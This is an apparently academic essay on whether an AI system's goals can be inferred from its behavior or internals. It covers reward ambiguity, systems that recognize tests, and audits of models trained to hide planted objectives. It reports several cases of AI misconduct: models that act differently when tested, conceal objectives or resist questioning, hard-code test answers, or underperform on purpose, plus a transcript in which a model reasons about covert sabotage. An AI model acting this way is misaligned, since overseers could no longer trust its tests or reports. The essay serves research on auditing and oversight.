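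Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues could accept most of this, since they follow Dennett and describe their score as evidence relative to chosen variables. Observers who agree on the variables, the environment and the model of errors will compute the same MEG score for the same policy, but the policy gives them no reason to agree on those choices. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest watching AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents, without trying to attribute goals to them, and concede that the simulations could become outdated as people find new uses for the systems.

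## Evidence from inside the system and from its training

Seeing how an agent arrives at its choices can separate explanations that fit the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and either choice ends the hand. She may want Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two possible rewards are exact negatives of each other.

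Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that she will win, or she may want to lose and think, from Bob's confidence, that she will. If Alice is a program and we can read her code, we can tell which. Code that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half shows that she wants the money, while code that estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls when it is below one half shows that she wants to lose.

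This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the program that watches Bob has a number labeled as Alice's chance of winning, but the number is really Bob's chance. Then a player who wanted the money would call when the number is below one half, if she took confident betting for a bluff. The code is the same under either reading of the label. Armstrong and Mindermann recognize this as the old problem of *symbol grounding*, the question of what connects a symbol inside a system to something in the world. They are interested in people, whose brains don't come with variable names.

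We could check the name by recording the number over many hands. If it tends to be high when Alice goes on to win, it is probably her estimate of her own chance of winning. But this assumes that she reads people reasonably well. If she reliably misreads them, her estimate of her own chance will be high when she is about to lose. Finding out what a symbol means therefore requires an assumption about the system's competence, much like the economists' assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

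### Tests that a system can recognize

Reading the code could also help with a simpler problem, which is that an observer never sees an agent's whole policy. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this for systems that may be able to tell when somebody is testing them. Each hypothesis θ about the system implies a policy π_θ(a | h, z). Here h is the interaction so far, and z is anything the system can observe that correlates with testing, such as the wording of a prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions:

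- The evaluator sees behavior on only a finite set of interactions.
- The hypotheses include some under which the system's behavior depends on z.
- Two of the hypotheses imply the same policy on every interaction in the tests and different policies elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test confined to those interactions can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of any test record is the product of the evaluator's and the system's probabilities, averaged over z, and all of these are the same under both hypotheses.

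Suppose two robots are tested only under bright lights. One always goes left, and the other goes left under bright lights and right under dim ones. Even ten thousand tests would not distinguish them, but anyone who knew their full policies could tell them apart. The theorem therefore concerns the step from observations to policy. Inferring a reward from the policy adds a further ambiguity, because different rewards can yield the same policy.

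The last assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. The theorem would also hold for a system that couldn't recognize tests but happened to act differently in situations nobody tested. Recognizing tests matters because it lets a system behave well in every test of a certain kind, so running more tests of that kind doesn't help. To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model to follow one rule when its instructions indicated a test and another when they indicated deployment.

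Santos-Grueiro also gives an upper bound on how much behavior can differ between tests and ordinary use. If the two are equally common, the overall probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the system's observations reveal about which of the two it is in. If they reveal nothing, I is 0 and the probabilities must be the same. The largest possible I is log 2, or 0.69, but even at 0.02 the bound allows a difference of 20 percentage points, so a faint clue could be enough for a large change in behavior.

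A system's written reasoning sometimes provides evidence about its goals that its actions don't. Anthropic published an audit transcript in which somebody cited a security policy to get a model to release another model externally. In its reasoning, the model wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. It also considered that the request might be a test, in which case refusing could build trust and bring it more autonomy for sabotage later. It looked up the policy, found that it didn't exist, and refused. A model without that goal would presumably have refused too, so an evaluator who saw only the refusal would have had no reason to look further. The reasoning is still output, though, and a system could write it without acting on it.

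### What probes found in a grid-world agent

For most systems, researchers have neither readable code nor a confession, but they can look at *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes while producing an answer. Arghal and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose moves through grids were described in earlier sections. They conjecture that it sometimes went for the useless key because it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its prompt.

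To find out what the model represented, they trained *probes*, small separate networks that predict some fact from the model's activations. One probe classified each square as agent, goal, wall or open floor, and was right about 70% of the time. It labeled the goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but often labeled neighboring squares as the goal too. Its best single guess at the position of the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps off, even on a 15 by 15 grid. It was less accurate on walls. The model seems to have had an imprecise map of the grid that was most accurate around the things that mattered for the task.

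Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. Just after the model finished reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% by chance. It got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases at best, which is far above the 0.1% expected by chance but shows only a faint trace of a longer plan.

The map helps show whether a bad move comes from a false belief or from a different goal, which behavior left open. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the map that the probe had recovered. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered one. Some of these matches must be luck, since a map with the goal slightly out of place often makes two of the four directions correct. Even so, the result suggests that many of the model's errors came from a poor map and not from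 a different goal.

This evidence doesn't show that the model had a goal of its own. The prompt named the square to reach, and any system that reads the grid will probably record where the marked square is. A model told to avoid that square would need the same record. The probe's "goal" label refers to a location, so finding that location doesn't reveal what the model is inclined to do about it. The moves and the plan show that the model mostly followed its instructions, which we could already see. The key is more interesting because nobody told the model to fetch it, but the map probe had no label for keys.

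Arghal and colleagues also did not establish that the model uses the information their probes read, and they leave that causal link as an open problem. They replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing every layer at the text of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid.

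### Looking for an objective that somebody planted

A method for reading goals is easier to judge when we already know the goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. Developers often train chatbots against a *reward model*, a network that scores answers. The researchers wrote documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The model first trained on these documents, then learned to act on 47 of the 52 biases and to conceal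 that it was doing so.

Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Their success is less impressive if they could search the training data, because the documents nearly state the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on such access. A developer auditing its own model would also have access to the training data, but that data would rarely contain anything so explicit.

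The five remaining biases test whether the training planted an objective or just 47 habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found that it also exploited biases it had seen described in documents but had not been trained to exploit. A general tendency to do what reward models rate highly would predict this, and so would a tendency to act out whatever the documents describe, but a list of separate habits would not. The evidence that there is an objective to find is behavioral, so the answer that audits are checked against also depends on interpretation.

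The replicated model also learned to resist questioning, and afterwards it almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioner already knew the biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits activations into thousands of features, which people name by looking at the texts that activate them. One feature became active whenever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending movies, and also on the documents about the Oxford study. But in the original model, before any of this training, the same feature responded mostly to technical text such as chemistry terms, so somebody naming it then would have called it something like "scientific language." The poker variable could only be misnamed in theory, but this feature's plausible name did change with training.

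Fraser-Taliente and colleagues automate the naming. They train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone, rewarding the pair for accurate rebuilding. The descriptions include many false claims about the text the model is reading, although claims about the text's general theme are more reliable than claims about specific details. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired translated English prompts with answers still in the original language. These examples supported that reading of the activations, which could have been another false claim.

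They also tried the descriptions on a model with the planted objective. AI agents that could read the descriptions found the objective without access to the training data, and did better than agents that couldn't read them. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, since they produced features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects those habits. Searching the data worked best when the agents had only the early documents. When they had all the training data, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected a bad objective to come from.

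### How often audits succeed

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the auditing game of Marks and colleagues 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* covers far more models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a helper model write many plain-text openings for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, and did not look inside the target.

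Tools that read or altered activations helped less. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Part of the problem was that the agent failed to use the clues the tools provided. For example, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder turned up relevant features, about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

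Most of these behaviors are things a model does in certain circumstances, so finding one reveals part of the model's policy that earlier observations had missed. It doesn't necessarily explain why the model behaves that way. An agent that discovers that a model flatters its users doesn't yet know whether the model wants their approval or has only learned a style.

Comparing a model with its earlier version can show which answers its latest training favored, which the finished model's behavior alone doesn't reveal. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both versions on ordinary web text and lists the words whose scores rose most often. The change in a word's score is the log of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a number that depends only on the text so far. Inverse reinforcement learning turns the same log ratio into an inferred reward when an agent is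 penalized for departing from a reference policy. On models with hidden biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The method needs only the probabilities of both versions, not their activations. It can detect changes in words too improbable to show up in samples, but it yields a list of topics, not an objective.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model with a panel of reference models. The researchers planted objectives such as promoting an invented brand of mousse, and in all six paired runs, the feature for the planted objective ranked first. But the ranking contrasted text in which the objective showed with text in which it didn't, so the researchers already knew which text would show it. Kocher and colleagues describe a harder exercise from 2025, in which auditors had to work out which of five models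 were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. They classified one of the five correctly.

All these models were deliberately given their secrets through narrow training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that such training changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make the model easier to audit than one whose behavior emerged gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits would carry over to behavior that arises naturally. Success rates may therefore be lower on the systems people most want to audit.

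### Which ambiguities the internals narrow

Interpreting a system's activations requires an assumption, as interpreting its behavior does, but the assumption can be much narrower. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem relies on a planner that returns the same policy for every reward. Behavior can't rule out this planner, because we never see what the agent would do with a different reward. Suppose the robot's program has a table with a number for each place, 1 for the workbench and 0 for the cupboard, and the robot goes wherever the number is highest. If we swap the two numbers, the robot goes to the cupboard. If we assume the table is the robot's reward, the swap shows that its planner doesn't ignore rewards.

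Someone could still insist that the table is part of the planner and that the real reward is something else. That reward would have no effect on what the robot does. Most people would deny that such a reward is a goal, but this is a view about what goals are, and it can't be derived from the program.

The sign-flipped explanation is harder to rule out. Under this explanation, the numbers record how much the robot dislikes each place, and it always goes where it will be most miserable. The code and the result of swapping the numbers would be the same either way, so even complete knowledge of the program doesn't determine the sign.

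| What trips to the workbench leave open | What the program can show | What we still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot has a goal or jammed steering | Whether a stored value affects its choice | A goal has to help produce behavior |
| Whether it wants the workbench, or wants the cupboard and has the layout wrong | Where its map puts the cupboard | Which entry on the map stands for the cupboard |
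| Which of several shaped rewards it uses | The numbers it stores | The numbers are rewards, not estimates of future reward |
| Whether it acts differently outside tests | Any step that depends on a cue, such as bright lights | We have understood the whole program |
| Whether it seeks what it chooses or chooses what it hates | Nothing | It goes for what it wants |

With shaped rewards, we can learn something from the program that we could not learn from any number of trips under the same conditions. If the robot plans from a table with 9 for entering the cupboard and −1 for each step there, we can predict that it will switch to the cupboard when its discount factor falls to 0.5.

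Language models have no such table that anyone can open, and it is unclear what drives they have, if any. The closest equivalent to swapping the robot's numbers is an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions included a rule rewarding even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the rule, but almost always gave an even one with it and never mentioned the reward. Text descriptions of its activations indicated that it knew even numbers earned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single point in the text. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

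Changing the activations had the effect that the label predicted, which is better evidence for the label than a probe provides. But small changes to the setup could alter the behavior. The edit also changed only the model's belief about which numbers earn the reward. It left in place whatever made the model prefer the reward to the user's request, and the experiment didn't locate that.

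## Whether "the system does not pursue X" is a well-posed specification

Suppose somebody buys the robot on the condition that it does not pursue getting into the cupboard. Watching the robot may not show whether the seller kept to the condition, because a robot that meets it and a robot that breaks it can behave alike. The answer is then unknowable from behavior. A more radical possibility is that there is no fact of the matter, so that nothing about the robot, inside or out, makes the condition true or false. The condition may also be ill-posed, which here means that its wording doesn't fix what would make it true. It doesn't say, for example, whether a robot that slips into the cupboard has broken it. (Russell called the inference of rewards ill-posed in another sense, that the data do not determine the answer.)

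These complaints call for different remedies. If the answer can't be determined from behavior, inspecting the robot's internals may reveal it. If the wording is the problem, inspection won't help until the buyer and seller agree on better wording. If there is no fact of the matter, they should drop the question.

We can try the condition on four robots:

- The workbench robot wants the workbench, knows the layout and goes there.
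- The misinformed robot wants the cupboard, is certain that the cupboard is on the left, and ignores its camera. It always goes left.
- The jammed robot has no goal. Its steering is stuck, so it always goes left too.
- The cupboard robot wants the cupboard and finds it wherever it is.

Most people would probably say that the cupboard robot and the misinformed robot pursue the cupboard and that the other two do not.

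### Counting compatible explanations

A reward *favors the cupboard* if it makes going right worth more than going left. The strictest version of the condition is that no planner-reward pair compatible with the robot's policy has a reward that favors the cupboard. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a compatible pair with such a reward always exists if nothing restricts the planner. For example, a reward of 1 for going right can be paired with a planner that returns the robot's actual policy whatever the reward, so every robot fails the condition.

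The most lenient version requires only that at least one compatible pair has a reward that doesn't favor the cupboard. The zero reward with the same planner is such a pair, so every robot passes, including one that drives into the cupboard on every trip.

Both versions are well-posed, but they are useless because we know the answer before we look at the robot. Using probabilities doesn't fix this by itself. Suppose the specification requires that, given the robot's policy, the probability that its reward favors the cupboard is at most 10%. If the observer initially treats all planners as equally likely, the policy never changes the observer's opinion about the reward. Flipping the sign of a reward reverses which side it favors, so an observer with no prior leaning assigns every robot a probability of about 50%.

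Behavior does not identify the reward even if we exclude planners that ignore the reward, on the grounds that they aren't pursuing anything. Consider a planner that chooses the best action under every reward, except that it goes left when the reward is 1 for going right. Paired with that reward, this planner is compatible with always going left. We could exclude it by assuming that planners treat similar rewards similarly, but this would not exclude the planner that always picks the worst action.

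### Fixing the planner and the environment

A useful version of the specification has to restrict the planner. Suppose the robot is Boltzmann-rational at an unknown temperature, on the dry floor, with a discount factor of 0.9. The rewards compatible with its behavior then differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and, because the temperature is unknown, positive scaling. By Skalse and Abate's theorems, these are exactly the changes that preserve the policy ordering. So behavior determines a claim about the reward, whatever policy the robot follows, if and only if the claim depends only on the policy ordering.

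A Boltzmann-rational robot's behavior determines whether "going right is worth less than going left" is true of it, since the claim is true if the robot goes left on more than half of its trips. "Going left is worth at least 1 more than going right" depends on the scale of the reward, so behavior determines it only if the observer also knows the temperature. An optimal robot's behavior determines less, since its trips to the workbench don't show how it ranks the cupboard and the window.

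The buyer may instead have meant that being in the cupboard gives the robot no reward. No policy determines whether this is true, because the shaped reward that gives 9 for entering the cupboard yields the same behavior as the original reward.

Skalse and Abate describe a procedure that could rescue a claim about amounts. It turns all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution into one standard reward. We choose a reference policy, write V(s) for the expected return from state s under that policy, and replace the reward for each step by the average over possible next states s′ of

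R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

If the reference robot tosses a coin at the start, the standard reward is 0.5 for going left, −0.5 for going right and 0 for staying anywhere. The original reward and the one that gives 9 for entering the cupboard both lead to these numbers. But if the reference robot always goes left, the standard reward for going right is −1, and if it always goes right, the standard reward for going right is 0. The buyer could therefore make "the cupboard gives no reward" true or false by choosing the reference robot. In all three cases, the standard reward is 1 higher for going left than for going right.

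The condition also has to specify the environment, because rewards compatible with the same observed behavior can favor opposite behavior when the dynamics change. Suppose the buyer requires that going right be worth less than going left on every floor. Seeing the robot go right on the dry floor would show that it fails this requirement, but seeing it go left there, however many times, wouldn't show that it meets it unless we assume something more about its reward.

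Even when the environment is specified, the verdict is reliable only if the assumption about the planner is correct. The misinformed robot goes left, so an observer who assumes that robots know the layout will conclude that this one prefers the workbench.

### A score below a threshold

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, doesn't assume a particular level of competence, so the buyer might prefer to limit the robot's signed MEG score for reaching the cupboard. The sign distinguishes seeking the cupboard from avoiding it.

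Suppose the limit is 0.1 per trip. A robot that goes right with probability q, where q is more than one half, has a score of

log 2 + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q),

which reaches 0.1 when q is about 0.72. The limit therefore allows the robot to drive into the cupboard on 72% of its trips. With only two options, a limit on the score is just a limit on visits in a less familiar unit.

The limit has to apply to each trip because scores add up. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and evidence accumulates. A robot that goes right 60% of the time scores 0.02 per trip, so if the limit were 1 in total, it would pass at first and fail after about 50 trips without having changed.

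Some measures could make the verdict depend on the units of the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues consider inserting a utility function into the standard maximum-entropy model of behavior without adjusting the rationality parameter. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log probability is then −0.13 if cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, and −0.018 if both numbers are doubled. With a limit of −0.1, the mouse would pass or fail depending on the scale used to express the same preference. MEG avoids this by considering every value of the rationality parameter.

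A buyer may not be able to name the exact goal to rule out. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. For such cases, they extend MEG to a class of utility functions by scoring the class on the best prediction that any function in it gives. The condition would then be that no goal in the class scores above the limit.

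The verdict can depend on which utilities the class contains. Suppose the robot can also go to the window and always does, and the class contains every utility that ranks no place above the cupboard. One such utility assigns 1 to both the cupboard and the window and 0 to the workbench. A robot optimizing it might split its trips evenly between the cupboard and the window, so the utility gives the real robot's choice a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for a random guess. The score is log(3/2) ≈ 0.41, so the robot fails for pursuing the cupboard, even though it never goes there.

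The robot passes if the class contains only utilities that put the cupboard ahead of everywhere else by at least half of their range. Its highest signed score is then 0. The buyer has to decide how far ahead the cupboard must be before the robot counts as pursuing it, and measuring the robot can't settle that.

### Bounds on outcomes

The buyer could leave the robot's goals out of the contract and require at most a 10% probability that the robot gets into the cupboard within an hour, in every environment of a stated class. This is a behavioral specification, because a policy and an environment together determine the probability of every path. The policy must specify what the robot does after every possible series of observations in any of the environments.

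To write such a bound, the buyer has to say what counts as X. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese, whether wanting cheese only together with olives counts, and whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy the goal of obtaining it. They doubt that such ambiguities are easy to resolve, and they may be right about what a mouse wants. But a buyer who is specifying outcomes can resolve them by choosing a definition, for example that the robot is in the cupboard once all its wheels are past the door.

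Testing is straightforward in any one environment. If the probability of a visit were 10% or more, 29 trips in a row without one would happen less than 5% of the time. To test for a limit of 1% by the same standard, the tester needs 299 such trips. Testing provides little evidence about untried environments, and a system that recognizes tests may behave differently elsewhere.

The bound should hold in each environment, not only on average. Suppose the cupboard is locked on 99 floors out of 100. The cupboard robot gets in only on the remaining floor, so its average is 1% and it passes easily. If somebody unlocks the other cupboards, it will enter all of them.

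An outcome bound is a flawed test of what a robot pursues for several reasons. One is that a robot can fail it because of side effects. On the floor where a robot that goes left slips into the cupboard 20% of the time, the workbench robot breaks the 10% limit. We could subtract the lowest probability that any policy could achieve on that floor, which is 20%, and limit the excess. The workbench robot's excess is 0. With this change, a robot no longer fails because of accidents it couldn't avoid, but it can still fail because of carelessness. If the robot could reach the window without slipping, the lowest achievable probability would be 0 and the workbench robot's excess would be 20 points, although it has no interest in the cupboard.

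The bound also does not cover incompetent pursuit, since the misinformed robot never reaches the cupboard on the dry floor. Nor does it cover goals the system never has occasion to pursue. A robot that values the workbench at 1, the cupboard at 0.5 and the window at 0 will go to the workbench as long as it is open, and to the cupboard whenever somebody blocks the workbench.

### Bounds on adaptation

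Another option is to require that the robot not change its behavior to reach the cupboard when someone blocks one route to it or opens another. This uses Kenton and colleagues' idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. To test the robot, we swap the workbench and the cupboard, let it see the new layout, and compare how often it goes left with the cupboard on each side. The robot meets the requirement if moving the cupboard to the left raises this rate by at most 10 percentage points. The rate rises by 100 points for the cupboard robot, falls by 100 for the workbench robot, and doesn't change for the jammed robot.

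Whether the robot follows the cupboard when it is moved is also a property of the policy, in the same broad sense. This test handles side effects better than an outcome bound does, because a robot that slips into the cupboard is not following it. But the test can confuse ends with means. If the robot wants a tool that is kept in the cupboard, it will follow the cupboard until somebody puts the tool elsewhere. The test also misses the robot for which the cupboard is a second choice, unless somebody blocks the workbench, and it misses the misinformed robot, which never adapts to anything.

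Philosophers face similar difficulties with dispositions such as fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a glass packed in foam is fragile even though it survives the fall. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, draws lessons from that debate for goals. The robot that would go to the cupboard if the workbench were blocked is like the glass that nobody drops. The misinformed robot is like the glass in foam, because its false map keeps its goal from showing in its behavior.

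The same two conditions can be written for language models. Rajcic and Søgaard's example is a model that tries to block administrators' access to its own weights. An outcome bound would limit how often the model locks administrators out on some class of servers, so a model that did so because of a badly written script would fail. A bound on adaptation would forbid the model from finding another way to lock them out after somebody closed the first, and the model with the bad script would probably pass. The two conditions can also give the same result. Arghal and colleagues' model picked up the useless key often enough to break a 10% limit, whatever the reason. It would probably fail a bound on adaptation too, but a proper test would require moving the key while leaving the rest of the grid alone.

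### The verdicts side by side

The table shows whether each version of "the robot does not pursue the cupboard" is true. "Open" means that the robot's behavior on the dry floor doesn't determine the answer. Rows that assume an optimal planner also assume that the robot takes every optimal action at least sometimes.

| Version of the condition | Workbench robot | Misinformed robot | Jammed robot | Cupboard robot |
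|---|---|---|---|---|
| What most people would probably say | true | false | true | false |
| No compatible explanation favors the cupboard, any planner allowed | false | false | false | false |
| Some compatible explanation does not favor the cupboard, any planner allowed | true | true | true | true |
| Going right is worth less than going left on the dry floor, optimal planner | true | true | true | false |
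| Entering the cupboard gives no reward, optimal planner | open | open | open | open |
| Going right is worth less than going left on every floor, optimal planner | open | open | open | false |
| Signed score for reaching the cupboard is at most 0.1, dry floor | true | true | true | false |
| At most a 10% chance of reaching the cupboard, dry floor | true | true | true | false |
| The same, where going left slips into the cupboard 20% of the time | false | false | false | false |
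| The same, with the workbench and the cupboard swapped | true | false | false | false |
| Going left becomes at most 10 points more likely when the cupboard moves to the left | true | true | true | false |

Below the top row, the misinformed robot and the jammed robot always get the same verdict. Both go left in every environment, so they have the same policy, and a requirement that depends only on the policy has to treat them alike. Swapping the two places makes the misinformed robot fail, but the jammed robot then fails too.

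So no behavioral specification can agree with the top row in every case. Either the two robots pursue different things and their behavior can't show it, or the top row is wrong about one of them.

### Whether coherence supplies the missing assumption

The versions that assume an optimal planner depend on that assumption being true. For very capable systems, one might hope that theory justifies it. Suppose a robot would pay a cent to exchange a wrench for a hammer, another to exchange the hammer for a saw, and a third to exchange the saw for the wrench. After three trades it has the same wrench and three cents less. According to *coherence arguments*, such cases show that an agent, whatever it cares about, does best to assign consistent numerical values to outcomes and maximize their expected sum. By this reasoning, a capable AI system would avoid such losses, so it would maximize expected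 utility and therefore pursue goals.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the study on learning biases, argued in 2018 that the last step fails. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) reconstructs his argument before replying to it. In this argument, any behavior maximizes some utility function. Even a creature that only twitches on the ground maximizes the copying reward, defined here over whole histories. The theory of rationality doesn't limit what an agent may care about. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then home hasn't been cheated, because they wanted to spend time there. So if we know only that a system maximizes expected utility, we know nothing about what it will do, and we can't infer that it behaves in what we would intuitively call a goal-directed way.

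Grace accepts that a coherent agent could twitch forever, but she objects that the argument concerns what is logically possible, while the question about AI systems is what is likely. She also objects that coherence depends on both an agent's behavior and its internal preferences, so an agent can look coherent without being so. She imagines two cars parked in driveways, each with a couple inside. The first couple are enjoying sitting there. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their conflict.

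She also describes an assistant program that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The program might just enjoy talking to the sales bot. But if it internally prefers its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one comparison to the next, then it is giving away money for nothing by its own standards. In that case, both the program and its makers have a reason to change it, and more coherent competitors will have an advantage over it.

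Grace expects reforms that make a system more coherent to leave it much as it was, with less conflict. A creature that is indifferent about buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated wish, such as riding a dolphin. She thinks it will usually pursue its aims more forcefully because it wastes less. She presents this as a guess and doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, given that people are still incoherent about the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years.

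The two positions are compatible, because Shah's concerns what follows from coherence alone and Grace's concerns how real systems tend to change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also grants that coherence is consistent with any history of behavior. *There are no coherence theorems* takes a third position, attributing the arguments to an error that has gone uncorrected for more than a decade. It explains that they all rely on the idea of a *dominated* strategy, which is worse than another in some respect that the agent cares about and better in none. So to tell whether the robot's trades are dominated, we have to know whether it minds losing the three cents, which is part of what we were trying to infer.

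Coherence helps the buyer a little. If Grace is right, a system that can notice and correct its own losses is unlikely to always choose what it likes least. This is a reason, independent of the observed behavior, to rule out the sign-flipped explanation. But a perfectly coherent robot could want either the workbench or the cupboard, so coherence doesn't help the buyer tell which. Grace also points out that coherence arguments may not apply at all to something without preferences, such as the jammed robot.

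### Goals as good interpretation

On Dennett's view, attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps us predict what the system does. Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed related views in separate papers, both called "Radical Interpretation." Davidson (1973) argued that an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language or beliefs has to assume that the speaker is right about most things. Lewis (1974) asked how the complete physical facts about a man called Karl fix what Karl believes, wants and means. His answer also depends on principles of charity, which require the interpretation to make Karl broadly reasonable.

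The strength of this position is that it treats charity as part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, rather than as a guess about the speaker that might be false. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we need normative assumptions to infer a reward, and an interpretivist can agree and add that these assumptions are part of what "want" means. The sign-flipped explanation is then no longer a rival, because if some state of the robot reliably sends it to the workbench and has no other effects, calling that state "hatred" of the workbench misuses the word.

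The misinformed robot is a harder case for this position. "It always goes left" predicts everything the robot does, so if behavior is all there is to interpret, the robot doesn't want the cupboard any more than the jammed one does. This is hard to accept if an engineer could correct one entry in its map and watch it drive to the cupboard. Lewis's interpreter can tell the two robots apart because he knows what is inside Karl as well as what Karl does, but this means Lewis's version gives up the idea that behavior is enough.

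Interpretivists disagree about what to say when two interpretations are equally good. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett accepted that there might be no deeper fact making one of them correct. Lewis believed that if two solutions met all the constraints perfectly, this would show that we hadn't found all the constraints. Davidson compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same facts with different numbers.

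Davidson's comparison fits the shaped rewards only while the discount factor stays fixed. At a discount factor of 0.9, "the cupboard gives 0" and "the cupboard gives 9 and then −1 a step" describe the same preferences on every floor, and asking which is true of the robot is like asking whether the temperature is really 20 °C or really 68 °F. At a discount factor of 0.5, the two descriptions imply different behavior. Whether there is a fact about the cupboard's reward therefore depends on which changes of circumstance we include when we describe the robot's behavior.

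### Goals as internal structure

Others hold that a goal is something in the mechanism. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* illustrates the difference between behavior and mechanism with two kinds of automaton. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each input, and a nondeterministic one may have several. A deterministic automaton can emulate a nondeterministic one, and is then nondeterministic in its behavior but deterministic in its mechanism. In the same way, a system could behave as if it had a goal without containing anything that works like one, or contain a goal that its behavior doesn't show.

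The best argument for this view is that systems change, since engineers repair robots and developers retrain and extend AI models. Updating the misinformed robot's map will make it start going to the cupboard, while the same update will do nothing to the jammed robot. A buyer who expects to update the robot has a good reason to care about the difference. On this view, the condition in the contract is either true or false, and inspection might reveal which even though behavior can't. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind, which intervene on a system to find out whether it only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores and stabilizes information about one.

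Grace's parked cars support this view less than they seem to. The cars look alike for an afternoon, but one will drive off and the other won't, so complete records of what they would do over time would differ. The example shows that a short observation can miss a conflict. The misinformed and jammed robots support the view better, because their policies are the same at all times and in every environment until somebody changes their internals.

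But anyone who looks inside a system has to know which structures count as goals. Rajcic and Søgaard object that mechanistic methods train a probe on common examples of systems that have goals, in the hope that it will generalize. The probe's results then depend on the judgment used to choose the examples. As earlier sections showed, even complete access to the robot's program doesn't reveal whether its table of numbers records what the robot likes or what it hates, and audits of real models often fail to find objectives that researchers planted in them. A structural definition makes the condition clear but may not make it easy to check.

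### Declaring the assumptions

*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* takes a middle position, arguing that when we discuss goals, we really care about a range of possible behaviors, some of them worrying. At present we often can't tell whether a given behavior is the kind a goal-directed system would show, which makes the risk hard to understand and detect. Even a purely structural definition of a goal would limit how the system can behave, so studying that range of behaviors would also help people who look for goals in the mechanism.

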